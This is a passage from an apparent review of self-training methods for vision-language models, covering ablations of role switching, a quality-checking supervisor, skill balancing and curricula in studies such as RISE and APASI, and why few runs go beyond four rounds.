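| Version | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles switch every 20 updates, no supervisor | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Roles switch every 5 updates, no supervisor | 50.4 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
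| Every 20 updates, with supervisor | 49.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Every update, with supervisor | 50.9 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Every 5 updates, with supervisor | 50.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Every 5 updates, with supervisor and skill balancing | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

After 60 updates, the supervisor's quality checks added 6.9 points when the questioner and solver roles switched every five updates, but only 0.8 points when they switched every 20. Faster switching lets the questioner respond sooner to the solver's current weaknesses, which can include asking bad questions. For Qwen3-VL 8B, removing the supervisor lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

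The supervisor's bonus for valid questions does not strongly deter unanswerable ones by itself. An unanswerable question with a difficulty score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a valid one with a score of 0.3 plus the 0.2 bonus. The supervisor's other task, removing bad samples before the solver trains on them, may therefore matter more.

Xu and colleagues tested how well the supervisor detects bad samples during the training of Qwen3-VL, using Qwen3.5-Plus as the judge. The supervisor caught about 90% of the bad samples, and about 70% of the samples it rejected were bad. If half of 100 candidates are bad, it removes 45 bad samples and about 19 good ones. This leaves 31 good and 5 bad, which raises the share of good samples from 50% to 86%. The supervisor showed no clear decline during training. That is encouraging for a model that judges its own labels, but Qwen3.5-Plus belongs to the same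 model family and may overlook some of the same errors.

Among the versions without skill balancing, switching between the questioner and solver after every update gave the best early score, but the score then stopped improving. Xu and colleagues suggest that the questioner starts targeting temporary weaknesses and that the solver has too little time to learn from one set of questions before the next. The differences are mostly below one point, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the best switching interval is uncertain.

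Balancing the six skills added between 0.1 and 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.0 point for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL gained the most on MATH-Vision, scoring 36.1 with balancing and 33.0 without, even though balancing limits the number of mathematics questions. The model may learn more from a smaller number of well-posed questions than from many estimates.

**Curricula.** APASI's curriculum lowers the share of replaced sentences from 60% to 20% over three rounds. Lu and colleagues compared it with the reverse order and with a constant share of 20% or 60%. On MM-Vet, only APASI's curriculum improved smoothly, and it had the best score after three rounds. In a single round, replacing 20% worked better than replacing 60%. The best evidence that the earlier rounds also mattered is that using 20% in every round gave a lower final score than the curriculum. However, Lu and colleagues made the comparison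 only on MM-Vet, where a difference of one point is about two answers.

Another APASI result suggests that new images can be more useful than extra rounds. One round on 6,000 images lowered CHAIR_S, a measure of hallucination, only from 51.0% to 46.0%, while one round on 130,000 lowered it to 23.2%. Three rounds on 23,000 images lowered it to 31.7%. The comparison is uneven because those three rounds provide about 69,000 training pairs, roughly half as many as the single large round. The three-round model also scored higher on MM-Vet than the 130,000-image model (34.4 against 32.2).

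### Few runs go beyond four rounds

Most preference studies stop after three or four rounds. CSR, OSCAR, APASI and SENA ran for three, and RLAIF-V for four. The VisPlay paper charts Qwen2.5-VL 3B over five rounds and presents the results as continued improvement, but its table of individual scores ends at the third. RISE alternates between its roles 12 times, but with only 60 updates for each role, it trains for about as long as three rounds of the older loops.

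Training time is one reason to stop early. A round of APASI takes almost nine hours on eight V100 GPUs, and about a third of that is spent making new pairs. But a short run can end before gains turn into losses. After 40 updates without a supervisor, Xu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL model still scored more than two points above its starting average, but after 60 it scored more than three points below that average.
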